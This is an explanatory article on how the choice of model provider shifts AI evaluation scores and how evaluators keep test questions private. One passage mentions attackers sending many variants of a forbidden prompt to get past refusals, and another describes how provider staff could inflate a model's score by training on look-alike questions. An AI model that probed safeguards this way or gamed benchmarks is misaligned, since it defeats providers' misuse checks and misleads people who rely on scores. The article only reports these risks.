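# How the choice of model provider affects AI evaluations

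## How a provider can change a model's score

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluator sends the model questions or tasks, collects the responses and calculates a score, which usually appears beside the model's name in a benchmark table. Evaluators often do not run the model themselves. Instead, they send the questions over the internet to a provider, the organisation whose servers run the model. Many models have several providers, and a provider may offer the same model in more than one configuration. An endpoint is one provider's service for one model, at one address and with one configuration.

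A single model name can therefore stand for many different services. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) propose that customers actually use a "service object" with eight parts: the model variant, the provider, the format of requests and responses, the length of text it can handle, the price, the speed, the reliability and the time of measurement. Several of them work on AI Ping, a service that routes requests between providers, so they have a commercial interest in such differences, but the definition does not depend on their data. The time of measurement matters because the model behind a name can change. The Chinese developer DeepSeek retired the model name deepseek-v4-flash on 10 September 2026, and its service now answers requests under that name with a newer model, V4.1 Flash. The change is recorded in *Model Providers*, part of the manual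 for Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

Readers use benchmark tables to compare models. If an evaluator accessed one model through its developer and another through a company that cuts off long answers, part of the gap between their scores comes from the cutoff. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, divides the choices behind a score into benchmark setup (the prompt, the tools, the scoring) and model access. Evaluators control the setup but only partly control access, because the provider makes many of the access choices and need not publish them. A company that picks a model from the table and then buys it from a cheaper source may also get worse results than it expected.

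### Four routes to a model

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that its developer sets through training and that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so the ways to access it depend mostly on who has a copy.

The most direct route is the first-party API, the service run by the company that developed the model. (An API, or application programming interface, is a way for one program to send requests to another.) A third-party host serves a model developed by someone else. Some hosts are large cloud platforms, such as Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure, and others are specialists, such as Together AI and Fireworks AI. An aggregator, such as OpenRouter, passes each request to one of several providers, so the evaluator doesn't have to write separate code for each. Evaluators can also run the model on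 hardware they own or rent. They are then the provider, so they control every setting described below and are responsible for getting each one right.

Closed models have few providers because the developer keeps the weights, and other companies need its agreement to serve the model. Inspect can reach OpenAI's closed models through OpenAI, Azure and Bedrock, and Anthropic's Claude models through Anthropic, Bedrock, Azure and Google's Vertex AI. It can reach Google's Gemini models through two services, both run by Google. Providers of the same model can differ in the tools they offer. Anthropic offers its newest tool for operating a computer's screen and mouse only on its own API and Vertex AI, as UK AISI notes, so an evaluation of computer use on Bedrock or Azure has to use an older tool.

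Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a provider can host it without waiting for a private copy. In late 2025, 23 of the 29 providers that Li and colleagues observed offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. The number of providers understates the variety because one provider can have several endpoints for the same model. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, DeepInfra has at least two endpoints for Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B, one labelled "fp8" (a reduced numerical precision) and one labelled "turbo".

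### From the question to the model

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and lets it run Python code to check its calculations. The example below follows one question through this test.

A request to a model starts in the evaluator's program. If the task uses tools, the program includes a scaffold, which is software that gives the model prompts and tools and runs it as an agent. For a multiple-choice question with a Python tool, the program assembles an instruction to finish with the letter of the chosen answer, the question with its four options, and a description of the tool. It also attaches settings. UK AISI's *Using Models* separates settings that affect the generated text from those that affect only the connection, such as how long to wait for a reply. The first group includes the sampling parameters, which control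 how random the model's choice of words is, and the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. A provider may reject some of these settings. For instance, Anthropic's API rejects the sampling parameter "temperature", and the evaluation framework Inspect then drops it with a warning, so an evaluator who set the same temperature for every model has not tested them all at that temperature.

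A client library turns the program's call into a network request. The result can depend on which parameters the provider supports and how the library handles unsupported ones. LiteLLM, a library with one interface to many providers, raises an error by default if the model does not support a parameter, but LiteLLM's *Drop Unsupported Params* describes an option that silently removes the parameter instead. Libraries also resend failed requests. Inspect retries recoverable errors indefinitely unless the evaluator sets a limit, with waits that grow from 3 seconds to 30 minutes. According to UK AISI's *Model Concurrency*, the openai and anthropic packages each make two retries of their own. Because of these retries, a slow run may be the only visible sign of a provider's errors.

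If the evaluator uses an aggregator, the request goes there next. By default, the aggregator OpenRouter picks a provider at random for each request, with weights that depend on price, speed, reliability and whether the provider's tool calls are well formed. Questions in the same evaluation may therefore go to different companies. A provider that does not support one of the request's parameters can still receive the request and ignore that parameter, unless the evaluator sets `require_parameters`. For a few parameters, including tools, OpenRouter sends the request only to providers that support them, if the model has any.

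The provider's own servers then check the request against two limits, both measured in tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The context window is the largest number of tokens, input and output together, that an endpoint can handle in one request. The output limit is the largest number it will generate in one response. Two providers of the same weights can set both limits differently. At this point a provider may also add a safety filter or rewrite the prompt.

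A model can only continue a sequence of tokens, so the provider's software uses a chat template, a set of rules that turns the messages and tool descriptions into the exact text the model reads. The template inserts special markers that show where each message begins and who sent it. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* compares two models that different teams trained from the same base model, Mistral-7B. One needs markers around each user message, and the other needs a label for each speaker. Both would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. Adding the start-of-text marker twice can also hurt performance, and if the software leaves out the marker that opens the model's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. A provider with an outdated template can make any of these mistakes even when the evaluator's request is correct.

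The resulting tokens go into the inference engine, the software that runs the model's computation on the hardware. Providers choose the engine (such as vLLM, SGLang, or a private version of either), the hardware, and the precision of the numbers. Storing the weights at lower precision is called quantization. Epoch AI notes that even the way a provider splits a model across several chips has a small measurable effect. This is because computers round after each arithmetic step, so adding numbers in a different order gives a very slightly different result. The difference usually doesn't change the output. But when two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token.

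The engine gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the sampling step uses these scores to pick one token. Temperature, T, sets how strongly the pick favours high scores. A token with score z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T), so a token that scores 1 point above another is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked at T = 1, and about 5.3 times as likely at T = 0.6. Another parameter, top_p, limits the pick to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

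Two hosts with the same weights and the same engine can sample differently in response to identical requests because their default settings can differ. When a request contains no temperature, OpenRouter does not add one, and the provider applies its own default. Together AI takes its defaults from a file that the model's developer publishes with the weights. According to Together AI's *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?*, the defaults for Llama 3.3 70B are a temperature of 0.6 and a top_p of 0.9. A vLLM server uses the same file unless its operator turns this off, an option that vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server* describes.

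### From the model back to the score

The engine adds the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the process until the model produces an end marker or the response reaches the output limit. Many current models write reasoning tokens before the answer, and these count towards the limit. A limit that is high enough for a one-letter answer can therefore stop the model before it finishes reasoning, so the evaluator receives no answer.

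The engine outputs a single stream of text, which has to be parsed into reasoning, any tool calls, and the answer. A tool call is a structured request by the model to run a function, which in this example means a piece of Python code. According to NVIDIA's *Reasoning Parsing (Dynamo)*, Dynamo, the company's software for serving models, runs the reasoning parser first and then the tool-call parser on the remaining text. Models mark these parts differently, so the operator has to choose the right parsers for each model. With the wrong parser, a tool call can reach the scaffold as ordinary text. The scaffold then doesn't run the code, and the model never gets the result.

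Providers also differ in whether they enforce the format of a tool call. OpenAI's API has a "strict" setting that restricts the model to arguments of the required form as it writes. A vLLM server accepts the same setting so that existing programs keep working, but ignores it, according to vLLM's *Tool Calling*. If the model can choose whether to call a tool, vLLM extracts the calls from the model's output, and the arguments may be malformed. Field names can also change. vLLM has renamed the field that holds the reasoning from `reasoning_content` to `reasoning`, and vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs* says the old name still works but may stop working in future.

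If the response contains a tool call, the scaffold runs the code, adds the result to the messages and sends the whole conversation back along the same path. A long agent task can repeat this hundreds of times, and each pass is another chance for an error. Once the model gives a final answer, a scoring program looks for the answer letter, typically by pattern matching. It scores a right answer that the output limit cut off the same way as a wrong one.

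### Three kinds of effect

A provider can make an evaluation impossible or unaffordable, shift the score systematically, or add noise. It helps to distinguish these problems because they have different remedies.

Li and colleagues define a set of feasible providers for each request. A provider belongs to the set only if it supports the request's format, has a long enough context window, and is available. They weigh speed, cost and risk against each other only within that set, because an endpoint with half the necessary context is no use for the task, however cheap or fast it is. A missing tool can also rule out an endpoint, as can a policy of storing prompts when the test questions must stay private. Li and colleagues treat price as something to trade off, but for an evaluator with a fixed budget it is also a limit. An evaluator who notices that an endpoint is unsuitable can use another provider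 or report no score, but one who runs the evaluation without noticing will probably publish a score that is too low.

A systematic shift moves the score in the same direction on every run. A wrong chat template, a low output limit or a quantized copy of the weights can cause one. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of endpoints, uses the term "endpoint fidelity" for how closely an endpoint's outputs match those of the first-party API. It lists undisclosed quantization, a swap to different weights and gradual change in the serving software as things that can reduce fidelity. The first-party API is a convenient but fallible standard, and some open-weight models don't have one. For those models, *Token Arena* uses the best available full-precision endpoint and marks the comparison as second-tier.

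Noise is variation between runs with no consistent direction. It comes from sampling and from the rounding differences described above, and averaging repeated runs reduces it. Suppose a model gives the same answer every time on 138 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions and has an even chance of being right on each of the other 60. Its score will vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points (√(60 × 0.25) ≈ 3.9 questions), and the average of four runs will vary half as much. If the host also lowers the score by 2 points, averaging more runs will not remove that loss. The size of such shifts has to be measured, and it varies by model and task.

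Some faults both add noise and lower the average score. An overloaded server fails on questions more or less at random, but a failed request can only turn a right answer into a wrong one. The size of the drop depends on how the evaluator handles errors. When Epoch AI compared providers, it retried each failed question up to three times and counted it as wrong if it still failed. For the scores on its public benchmarking page, it almost always makes sure that no errors remain before it reports a result. That policy works only if the evaluation program recognises the errors. Li and colleagues found providers that return an empty response with status code 200, the web's standard signal for success. A program that checks only the code will record a blank answer and mark it wrong.

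An aggregator can split an evaluation's questions among several providers of the same model. If two providers' scores differ by several points and the aggregator divides the questions between them at random, the measured score falls somewhere between the two and depends on the split. Repeating the run makes the average more stable, but that average still reflects a mix of providers, in proportions that the aggregator may change within minutes.

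## How far scores differ between providers of the same model

Most endpoints for an open-weight model score within about 5% of a carefully configured copy of the same model, but roughly one in ten scores a fifth to a third lower. These figures come from tests of five models in 2026. They provide little evidence about closed models, which have few providers to compare.

### Two comparisons from 2025

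OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, in August 2025. That month Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models and the services that host them, tested it at 11 providers on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 30-question school competition. The company ran the whole test 32 times at each provider, with reasoning effort set to high. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports a median score of 93.3% (28 of 30 questions) at six of the providers. The medians at the other five were 90.0% (Parasail), 86.7% (Groq), 83.3% (Amazon), 80.0% (Azure) and 36.7% (CompactifAI).

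CompactifAI sells heavily compressed versions of open models, which probably accounts for much of its low score. Azure's problem was an old version of vLLM that ignored the requested reasoning effort, so every request ran at medium. Microsoft fixed this within days. By 20 August, Azure's and Groq's medians had both risen to 93.3%. Amazon's had slipped to 80.0%, but that drop of 3.3 points is equivalent to a single AIME question.

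The scores are now out of date because providers have changed their software many times since. But Azure's case still shows that one ignored setting can cause a 13-point gap, and that fixing it can close the gap. Anyone who evaluated the model on Azure before the fix got a medium-effort score and would reasonably have labeled it high-effort.

In late 2025 Epoch AI ran a broader experiment on GPQA-Diamond. It tested gpt-oss-120b at all three reasoning levels, Z.ai's GLM-4.6, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, and two versions of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, changing only the provider for each model. Each provider's score was the average of four runs instead of the 8 to 32 that are normal for this benchmark, because more runs would have cost too much. OpenRouter paid for the requests that went through its platform, but Epoch AI kept full editorial control.

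Scores differed between providers for every model, by amounts that varied from model to model. Part of the difference came from failed requests, which Epoch AI counted as wrong answers. Its scores therefore reflect both how well the model answers and how often the endpoint answers at all. For example, if a model gets 80% of questions right but an endpoint still rejects 10% of requests after retries, the score falls to 72%. Six providers lost points because of rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can send in a given time. Most of the rate-limit errors came from GLM-4.6 requests sent through OpenRouter. An evaluator who waits and retries until every question has an answer would not see this part of the gap.

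More retries would not have fixed some other faults. A few providers returned empty responses or cut them off early. Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning effort setting from OpenRouter, so gpt-oss-120b performed the same at all three effort levels, much as it had on Azure that summer. Epoch AI dropped any provider whose output limit was too low for the test. The experiment therefore overstates the gap that an evaluator who retried more would find among the remaining providers, and leaves out some endpoints that would probably have done worst.

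The second part of the experiment used the retail tasks of tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent deals with a simulated customer. GLM-4.6 played both roles, and the same provider always served both. A faulty endpoint could therefore lower the score by causing the agent to make mistakes or by making the customer behave strangely.

Epoch AI also found that providers were noticeably worse at serving GLM-4.6, which was new, than the more established Qwen3. It attributes this to bugs that are present when a new model launches and that providers fix over time. Azure's quick repair is consistent with this explanation. However, the comparison involves only a few models, and GLM-4.6 also had the most rate-limit errors, which may reflect demand more than bugs. If the pattern is general, it is a problem for independent evaluators, who want to test new models as soon as possible.

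### How much of a gap can be chance

On a test with only 198 questions, two scores can differ by several points by chance. The usual formula for the standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For one run at 77%, this is √(0.77 × 0.23/198), or about 3 points. If two providers' scores each have a standard error of this size, the standard error of the gap between them is √2 times as large, about 4.2 points, so a gap of up to 8 points would not be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

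Popular evaluation programs use different prompts for GPQA-Diamond, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss-120b, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not significant, and scores varied by a similar amount when Epoch AI repeated the evaluation without changing anything.

The formula treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool, so much of the 3-point error comes from which 198 questions were drawn. Another set might have been easier or harder. When two providers answer the same questions, a harder set lowers both scores and barely changes the gap between them.

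The earlier example shows how much this helps. The model answers 138 questions the same way every time and has an even chance of getting each of the other 60 right. Suppose 122 of the 138 steady answers are right. The model then averages 152 correct answers, or 77%. Two providers that both serve it perfectly will agree on all 138 and disagree on about half of the other 60, so the gap between their scores depends on about 30 questions. The standard error of the gap is √30, or about 5.5 questions, which is 2.8 percentage points instead of 4.2.

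Repeated runs then help much more than they would if each provider had its own questions:

| Runs at each provider | Standard error of the gap, different questions | Standard error of the gap, same questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 points | 2.8 points |
| 4 | 3.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 16 | 3.3 points | 0.7 points |

Repeated runs average out the randomness in the model's answers but not the error from the choice of questions. If the providers are tested on different questions, the error therefore never falls much below 3 points. If they are tested on the same questions, four runs are enough to detect a gap of about 3 points, and about 15 runs at each provider give an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 2 points. The advantage of using the same questions depends on the model. It would disappear if the model guessed at random on every question, because its answers would not be consistent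 from one run to the next.

For each question, an evaluator can subtract the second provider's average score from the first's. The mean of the 198 differences is the gap between the providers, and the standard deviation of the differences divided by √198 is the gap's standard error. This calculation requires both providers' results for every question, so two published averages are not enough.

People comparing many providers naturally look at the best and worst scores, which would differ by chance even if the providers were identical. With 15 identical providers, the highest and lowest scores will on average be about 3.5 standard deviations apart. In the example, the average of four runs has a standard deviation of about 1 point, so a chart of 15 providers would typically show a gap of 3 to 4 points between the top and the bottom even if none of them had a fault.

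### The Endpoint Accuracy Index

The Endpoint Accuracy Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched on 4 August, is the most extensive comparison now available and uses many more repeats than Epoch AI's experiment. For each model, the company runs its own reference deployment of the official weights with the developer's recommended settings and precision. It publishes the commands it used so that others can check or copy the setup. The index gives every other endpoint's score as a percentage of the reference deployment's score.

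The index combines three tests with equal weight. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes the current version:

| Test | Ability | Tasks | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4-500 | Calling tools correctly, including several at once or over several turns, and recognising when no tool is needed | 500 | 3 |
| HLE-250 | Answering very hard, expert-written academic questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 250 | 10 |
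| AA-LCR-25 | Reasoning across several long documents, about 100,000 tokens per question | 25 | 25 |

If an endpoint scores a₁, a₂ and a₃ on the three tests and the reference scores r₁, r₂ and r₃, the index is

100 × (a₁/r₁ + a₂/r₂ + a₃/r₃) / 3.

An average of ratios can hide a large loss in one ability. At launch, some endpoints for gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on the tool-calling test, which is 59% of the reference score of 37%. An endpoint with only this fault would have an index of 86%, which looks like a moderate loss on every test. The fault might not affect a multiple-choice test without tools, but it would be a serious problem for an evaluation of agents.

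The tests also exaggerate ordinary differences, because the company chose them to separate endpoints from one another. Each is a subset of a larger benchmark, weighted towards the harder tasks, so an index of 80% doesn't mean that an endpoint would get 80% of the correct score on GPQA-Diamond.

Artificial Analysis runs each endpoint at the highest reasoning mode, the largest output limit and the longest context window it supports. It uses the temperature the developer recommends, or 0.6 for a reasoning model without a recommendation. An endpoint with a low output limit therefore scores lower, which is appropriate if the aim is to measure what a customer can get. An evaluator who leaves these settings at their defaults may get lower scores than those in the index.

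Each result has a 95% confidence interval, which the company calculates from the variation between repeats and the uncertainty of the reference. An endpoint counts as matching the reference if its interval contains 100%. About one in twenty faultless endpoints will fail this test by chance, so a single marginal failure in a long list is weak evidence of a fault.

Version 1.1 raised the number of repeats on the long-document test from 10 to 25, which should narrow that test's interval by more than a third. It also corrected the answer keys for two of the 25 questions and updated the model that judges the answers. The extra repeats make the result for these 25 questions more precise, but the test would need more questions to measure how an endpoint does on other long documents.

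### Results by model

By late 2026 Artificial Analysis had published results for many endpoints of five models. The figures for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are from version 1.0 of the index, and those for the other three models are from version 1.1.

| Model | Endpoints with a result | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 15 | 78% | 98% | 104% |
| GLM-5.3 | 25 | 67% | 97% | 99% |
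| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 73% | 98% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 11 | 95% | 99% | 101% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 97% | 101% | 107% |

Of these 71 results, 59 are within 5 percentage points of the reference, seven are at 81% or below, and the other five lie elsewhere. An evaluator who picks an endpoint without checking will therefore probably get a nearly correct score, but has a modest chance of getting a badly wrong one. The median barely helps estimate that chance, because it is close to 100% for every model in the table.

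The providers with low scores on gpt-oss-120b are large, well-known companies. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* puts Google Vertex at 78% and Together AI at 81%, followed by Groq, Cerebras and Novita at 90% to 93%. The other ten providers are at 97% or higher. The model was more than a year old by then, so the providers had had plenty of time to fix early bugs. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has the narrowest spread of the five, from 95% at Databricks to 101% at Parasail and Together AI, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. A model's age is a poor guide to how well any one endpoint serves it, though Epoch AI's finding that providers serve new models worse may hold on average.

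GLM-5.3 has the most endpoints and the lowest single result. In Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, 22 of the 25 results are between 95% and 99%, and the other three are 77%, 73% and 67%. Artificial Analysis' *Scaleway* confirms that the lowest result is Scaleway's. The 77% endpoint is probably FriendliAI's, because it costs $4.53 per task, the same figure that Artificial Analysis' *FriendliAI* gives for the company's service. The 73% endpoint is probably one of LithosAI's two.

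None of the 25 endpoints reaches 100% of the reference score. If the good ones all matched the reference and differed only by chance, about half of them should be above it. The reference may have scored high by chance. Every endpoint's score is divided by the same reference score, so if that is 2% or 3% too high, every result is too low by about the same proportion. Nearly all providers may also lose a little accuracy compared with a careful deployment. The composite scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the choice between endpoints doesn't depend on it, because an error in the reference affects them all in much the same way.

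DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the opposite pattern. In Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro (Reasoning, Max Effort) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern*, six of the nine endpoints score above 100% of the reference score, and DeepSeek's own service is the highest at 107%. Chance may account for some of this. But DeepSeek knows best how to run its own model, so the reference deployment may also have fallen slightly short of what the weights can do. A score of 100% is therefore best read as matching what one competent team achieved.

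A provider that does well with one model can do badly with another. FriendliAI scored 100% of the reference on GLM-5.2 but 77% on GLM-5.3, while DeepInfra rose from 73% to 96%. The GLM-5.2 figures are from Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*, which also lists Scaleway at 75%, compared with its 98% on gpt-oss-120b. Together AI scored 81% on gpt-oss-120b and 101% on Kimi K3. Because scores vary this much by model, a general ranking of providers would mislead evaluators, who need the result for the particular model they are testing.

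Results also change over time, though old and new tests are hard to compare. In August 2025 Together AI was in the leading group on AIME and Amazon was near the bottom. A year later Amazon Bedrock had the highest index for the same model, at 104%, and Together AI had the second lowest. The reversal may partly reflect changes at the two companies. But AIME has no tools or long documents, so an endpoint could have scored well on it in 2025 and still had faults that only the newer tests expose. Artificial Analysis dates each result and describes it as a snapshot.

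The lowest results are so far below 100% that chance is unlikely to explain them. Artificial Analysis found that, at launch, the lowest-scoring endpoints for GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b produced roughly half as many output tokens as the reference, either because output limits cut off answers or because the model reasoned less. Small differences may be due to chance. The 11 results for Kimi K3 span 6 points, about the spread expected from 11 identical endpoints if each result had a standard error of 2 points. Without the confidence intervals, there is no good reason to prefer the endpoint at 101% to the one at 98%.

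### Provider effects and scaffold effects

Epoch AI says that the scaffold has "the single biggest impact on the overall performance". It also says, apparently in conflict with this, that the model's provider is the biggest source of variance in evaluation results, especially for open models.

Benchmark setup affects scores on tasks in which the model works as an agent. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix problems in real software, switching the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. On a plain question-and-answer test like GPQA-Diamond, there is little for a scaffold to do.

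In its second statement, which is about model access, Epoch AI considers the provider a larger cause of variation than the client library or the aggregator. It also calls bugs and instability at providers the biggest source of evaluation errors. Those errors are malfunctions, whereas the scaffold can change a score by 15% even when everything works as intended.

Epoch AI did not vary the scaffold and the provider together on the same model and benchmark, so neither statement directly compares their effects. The index allows a rough comparison, though the tests are different and the units don't quite match. Most endpoints are within 5% of the reference, a smaller difference than the largest scaffold effects, but the worst are 20% to 33% below it, which is a larger one. The scaffold therefore probably matters more than the provider unless the endpoint is bad, in which case the provider can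 matter more.

The two effects can also interact. A faulty endpoint will lower scores more for a scaffold that relies on the provider to format tool calls than for one that reads commands from the model's ordinary text. An evaluator comparing the two scaffolds there could conclude that the second is better designed, even though the difference would disappear at another provider.

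## Choosing a host, and keeping test questions private

An evaluator who cared only about accuracy would run an open-weight model on its developer's own service, or on whichever endpoint came closest to a careful deployment. But many evaluators also need to keep their questions secret, because a model that saw a test during training can score well without having the ability the test measures. The developer has the most to gain from seeing the questions, so the service that gives the most accurate results can also be the riskiest place to send them.

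### The four routes compared

| Route | Match with the developer's configuration | Who receives the questions | When it becomes available | Effort | Can others repeat the run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-party API | Usually closest | The developer | At release | Low | Only while the service stays the same |
| Third-party host | Usually close, sometimes poor | The host | When the host has the weights | Low, plus checks | Only while the host's setup stays the same |
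| Aggregator | Depends on which host answers | The aggregator and one or more hosts | When its hosts offer the model | Lowest, plus checks | Poorly, unless one host answers everything |
| Own hardware | Depends on the evaluator's skill | Nobody outside, or the owner of rented machines | When the weights are public | High | Yes, with the same weights and software |

In the first days after a release, the developer's service is often the only way to run a new model, even an open-weight one. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and published the weights later, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Z.ai did the same with GLM-5.3, which it released on 14 August, according to NIST, the US standards agency. An evaluator who wants a score that soon has to accept the developer's data terms or negotiate better ones.

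Epoch AI says that developers' services often give worse data security guarantees than third-party hosts. Evaluators with private tests may therefore prefer a third-party host, but they then have to check whether it serves the model properly. In practice, they do this by trying to reproduce known scores on one host after another. Epoch AI calls this laborious and costly, and names it as a main reason evaluations of open models take so long.

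An aggregator makes it easy to try many hosts, but it also adds a company that handles the prompts. By default, OpenRouter's `data_collection` setting allows hosts that may store prompts. Unless the evaluator restricts requests to one host, several may receive the test questions.

Evaluators who run a model on their own hardware can record the exact weights, software version and settings, so that anyone with similar machines can repeat the run. Obtaining the hardware can be difficult, though. For Kimi K3, NVIDIA lists eight of its GB300 units as the test hardware. Evaluators can rent the machines instead of buying them, but they still have to set up the model themselves.

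### How stored prompts can expose a test

Every provider has to process a test question to answer it, and storing the question afterwards creates a risk that it will leak. If stored prompts enter the training data, a later model may memorise the questions. Someone who breaks into the provider's systems could also publish the questions, and other developers might then collect them from the web without realising they are test questions.

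Staff with access to stored prompts are a subtler risk. An evaluation is easy to spot in a log because hundreds of unrelated questions arrive from one account, all with the same instruction about how to format the answer, often within days of a model's release. An employee who found the questions could raise the model's score without copying any of them, by training it on new questions of the same kind. A search of the training data for exact matches would not detect this.

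Providers normally receive only the questions, because the answer key stays in the evaluator's scoring program. But the provider's log also contains the model's responses, and a strong model gets many questions right, so the log can serve as a rough answer key. Agent tasks expose more, because the provider also sees the files, error messages and anything else the agent's tool calls return from the test environment.

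The risk also grows with the number of companies that receive the questions. Suppose each host has a 2% chance of leaking them, independently of the others. An evaluator who sends the private test to 15 hosts to see which serves the model best has a 26% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵) of at least one leak. The evaluator can instead compare hosts using public questions and send the private ones only to the chosen host.

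### What zero data retention can and cannot guarantee

Zero data retention is a provider's commitment not to store prompts or responses after answering. If the provider keeps the commitment, there is no log for staff to read, a thief to steal or a training team to use. An evaluator cannot confirm from outside that the provider is keeping it, because a server that stores a copy returns the same response as one that doesn't. The evaluator therefore has to rely on the contract, the provider's reputation and any independent audit of its systems.

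The ARC Prize Foundation is unusually open about how it keeps test questions private. It runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which test whether a system can work out the rule behind an unfamiliar puzzle. ARC Prize requires zero data retention from every model provider it tests and signs confidentiality agreements where it can. It acknowledges that some tasks may still leak over time, so it calls the set it sends to outside services "semi-private". It also turns off web search, because a model's search query could expose part of a task on the web.

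As a further precaution, ARC Prize releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year, so that fresh tasks replace those that many providers have handled. It also compares scores on public and semi-private tasks, and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private set has leaked. The gap is hard to interpret when models score near the maximum. Many of the models in ARC Prize's *Results* now score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which leaves almost no room for a gap whether or not anything leaked.

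A data retention agreement binds only the company that signed it, so an evaluator that reaches the host through an aggregator needs a separate agreement with the aggregator. Even with both agreements in place, the evaluator can expose the test questions by publishing its logs. Epoch AI publishes full transcripts for most of the benchmarks it runs, but for FrontierMath, its set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, it publishes only the transcripts for ten public questions. It also requires visitors to its log viewer to solve a CAPTCHA, which keeps out programs that collect text for training.

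### Models with compulsory retention

For some models, the developer requires prompts to be stored. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a policy that took effect on 9 June 2026, when the company released Claude Fable 5. Prompts and responses for Anthropic's most capable models, which it designates as "covered", are kept for 30 days on every platform that offers those models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* currently lists Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the corresponding versions of Mythos, which only approved partners can use. The existing terms still apply to other Claude models.

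Switching hosts changes who stores the data but does not prevent storage. Amazon keeps data from Bedrock, and Google keeps data from its cloud platform. Customers who buy directly from Anthropic choose the retention setting for each workspace, a division of their account. Zero retention is not available in a workspace that can reach a covered model, so an evaluator should test Fable in its own workspace and run private tests of other Claude models in a different one.

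Anthropic's reason is that some misuse shows up only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works. By default its staff cannot read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can read those that its automated systems flag. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for longer than 30 days. This is awkward for safety evaluators, because a private test of hacking or biology skills, with every question repeated many times, looks a lot like the misuse the system is built to find. The most sensitive questions are therefore probably the most likely to be read by a person.

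The policy soon affected published evaluations. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it would have had to hand over its private tasks, and that some other evaluators withheld their questions. Anthropic revised the policy within three months. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that can store the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account and send any warnings to the customer's staff, without an Anthropic employee needing to read anything. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can have zero retention on the Fable models.

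ARC Prize has since published scores for all three Fable models, including 89.2% for Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-2. It presumably obtained zero retention first, as its own rule requires. Other evaluators can't assume they will get the same terms. Anthropic offers the temporary option for a customer's "internal business applications", which may not include a benchmark for publication. Anthropic can also withdraw the option.

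OpenAI took a different approach. In August 2026 it announced Private Safety Processing, a way to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' prompts and outputs, as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports. In both cases automated systems still examine the text. An evaluator has to ask what those systems record, because a provider could delete a prompt and keep a summary of it.

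### What organisations with private tests do

ARC Prize deals with the conflict mainly by contract. It tests an open-weight model on the developer's own service if there is one, and on another public provider otherwise. Using the developer's service gives it the developer's configuration, but it has to rely on the developer's promise. It reports leading scores only on its semi-private and private tasks, to protect against overfitting and contamination (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

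It also has a fully private set, which it uses for a competition on the data science platform Kaggle. Under ARC Prize's rules, entries run there without internet access, so they cannot call GPT, Claude or any other model over an API. Any evaluator that lets no outside company see its questions can test only models it can run itself, so it can't compare open models with closed ones.

Epoch AI uses third-party hosts when it runs FrontierMath on open-weight models, to keep the problems from the models' developers. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, does the same with its private tasks. But FrontierMath is not equally private from every developer. OpenAI paid for the 300 core problems and owns them. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI has access to the problems and solutions, except for the solutions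 to a further set of 50, and Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. Running Kimi K3 on a careful host keeps the problems from Moonshot but doesn't change OpenAI's access.

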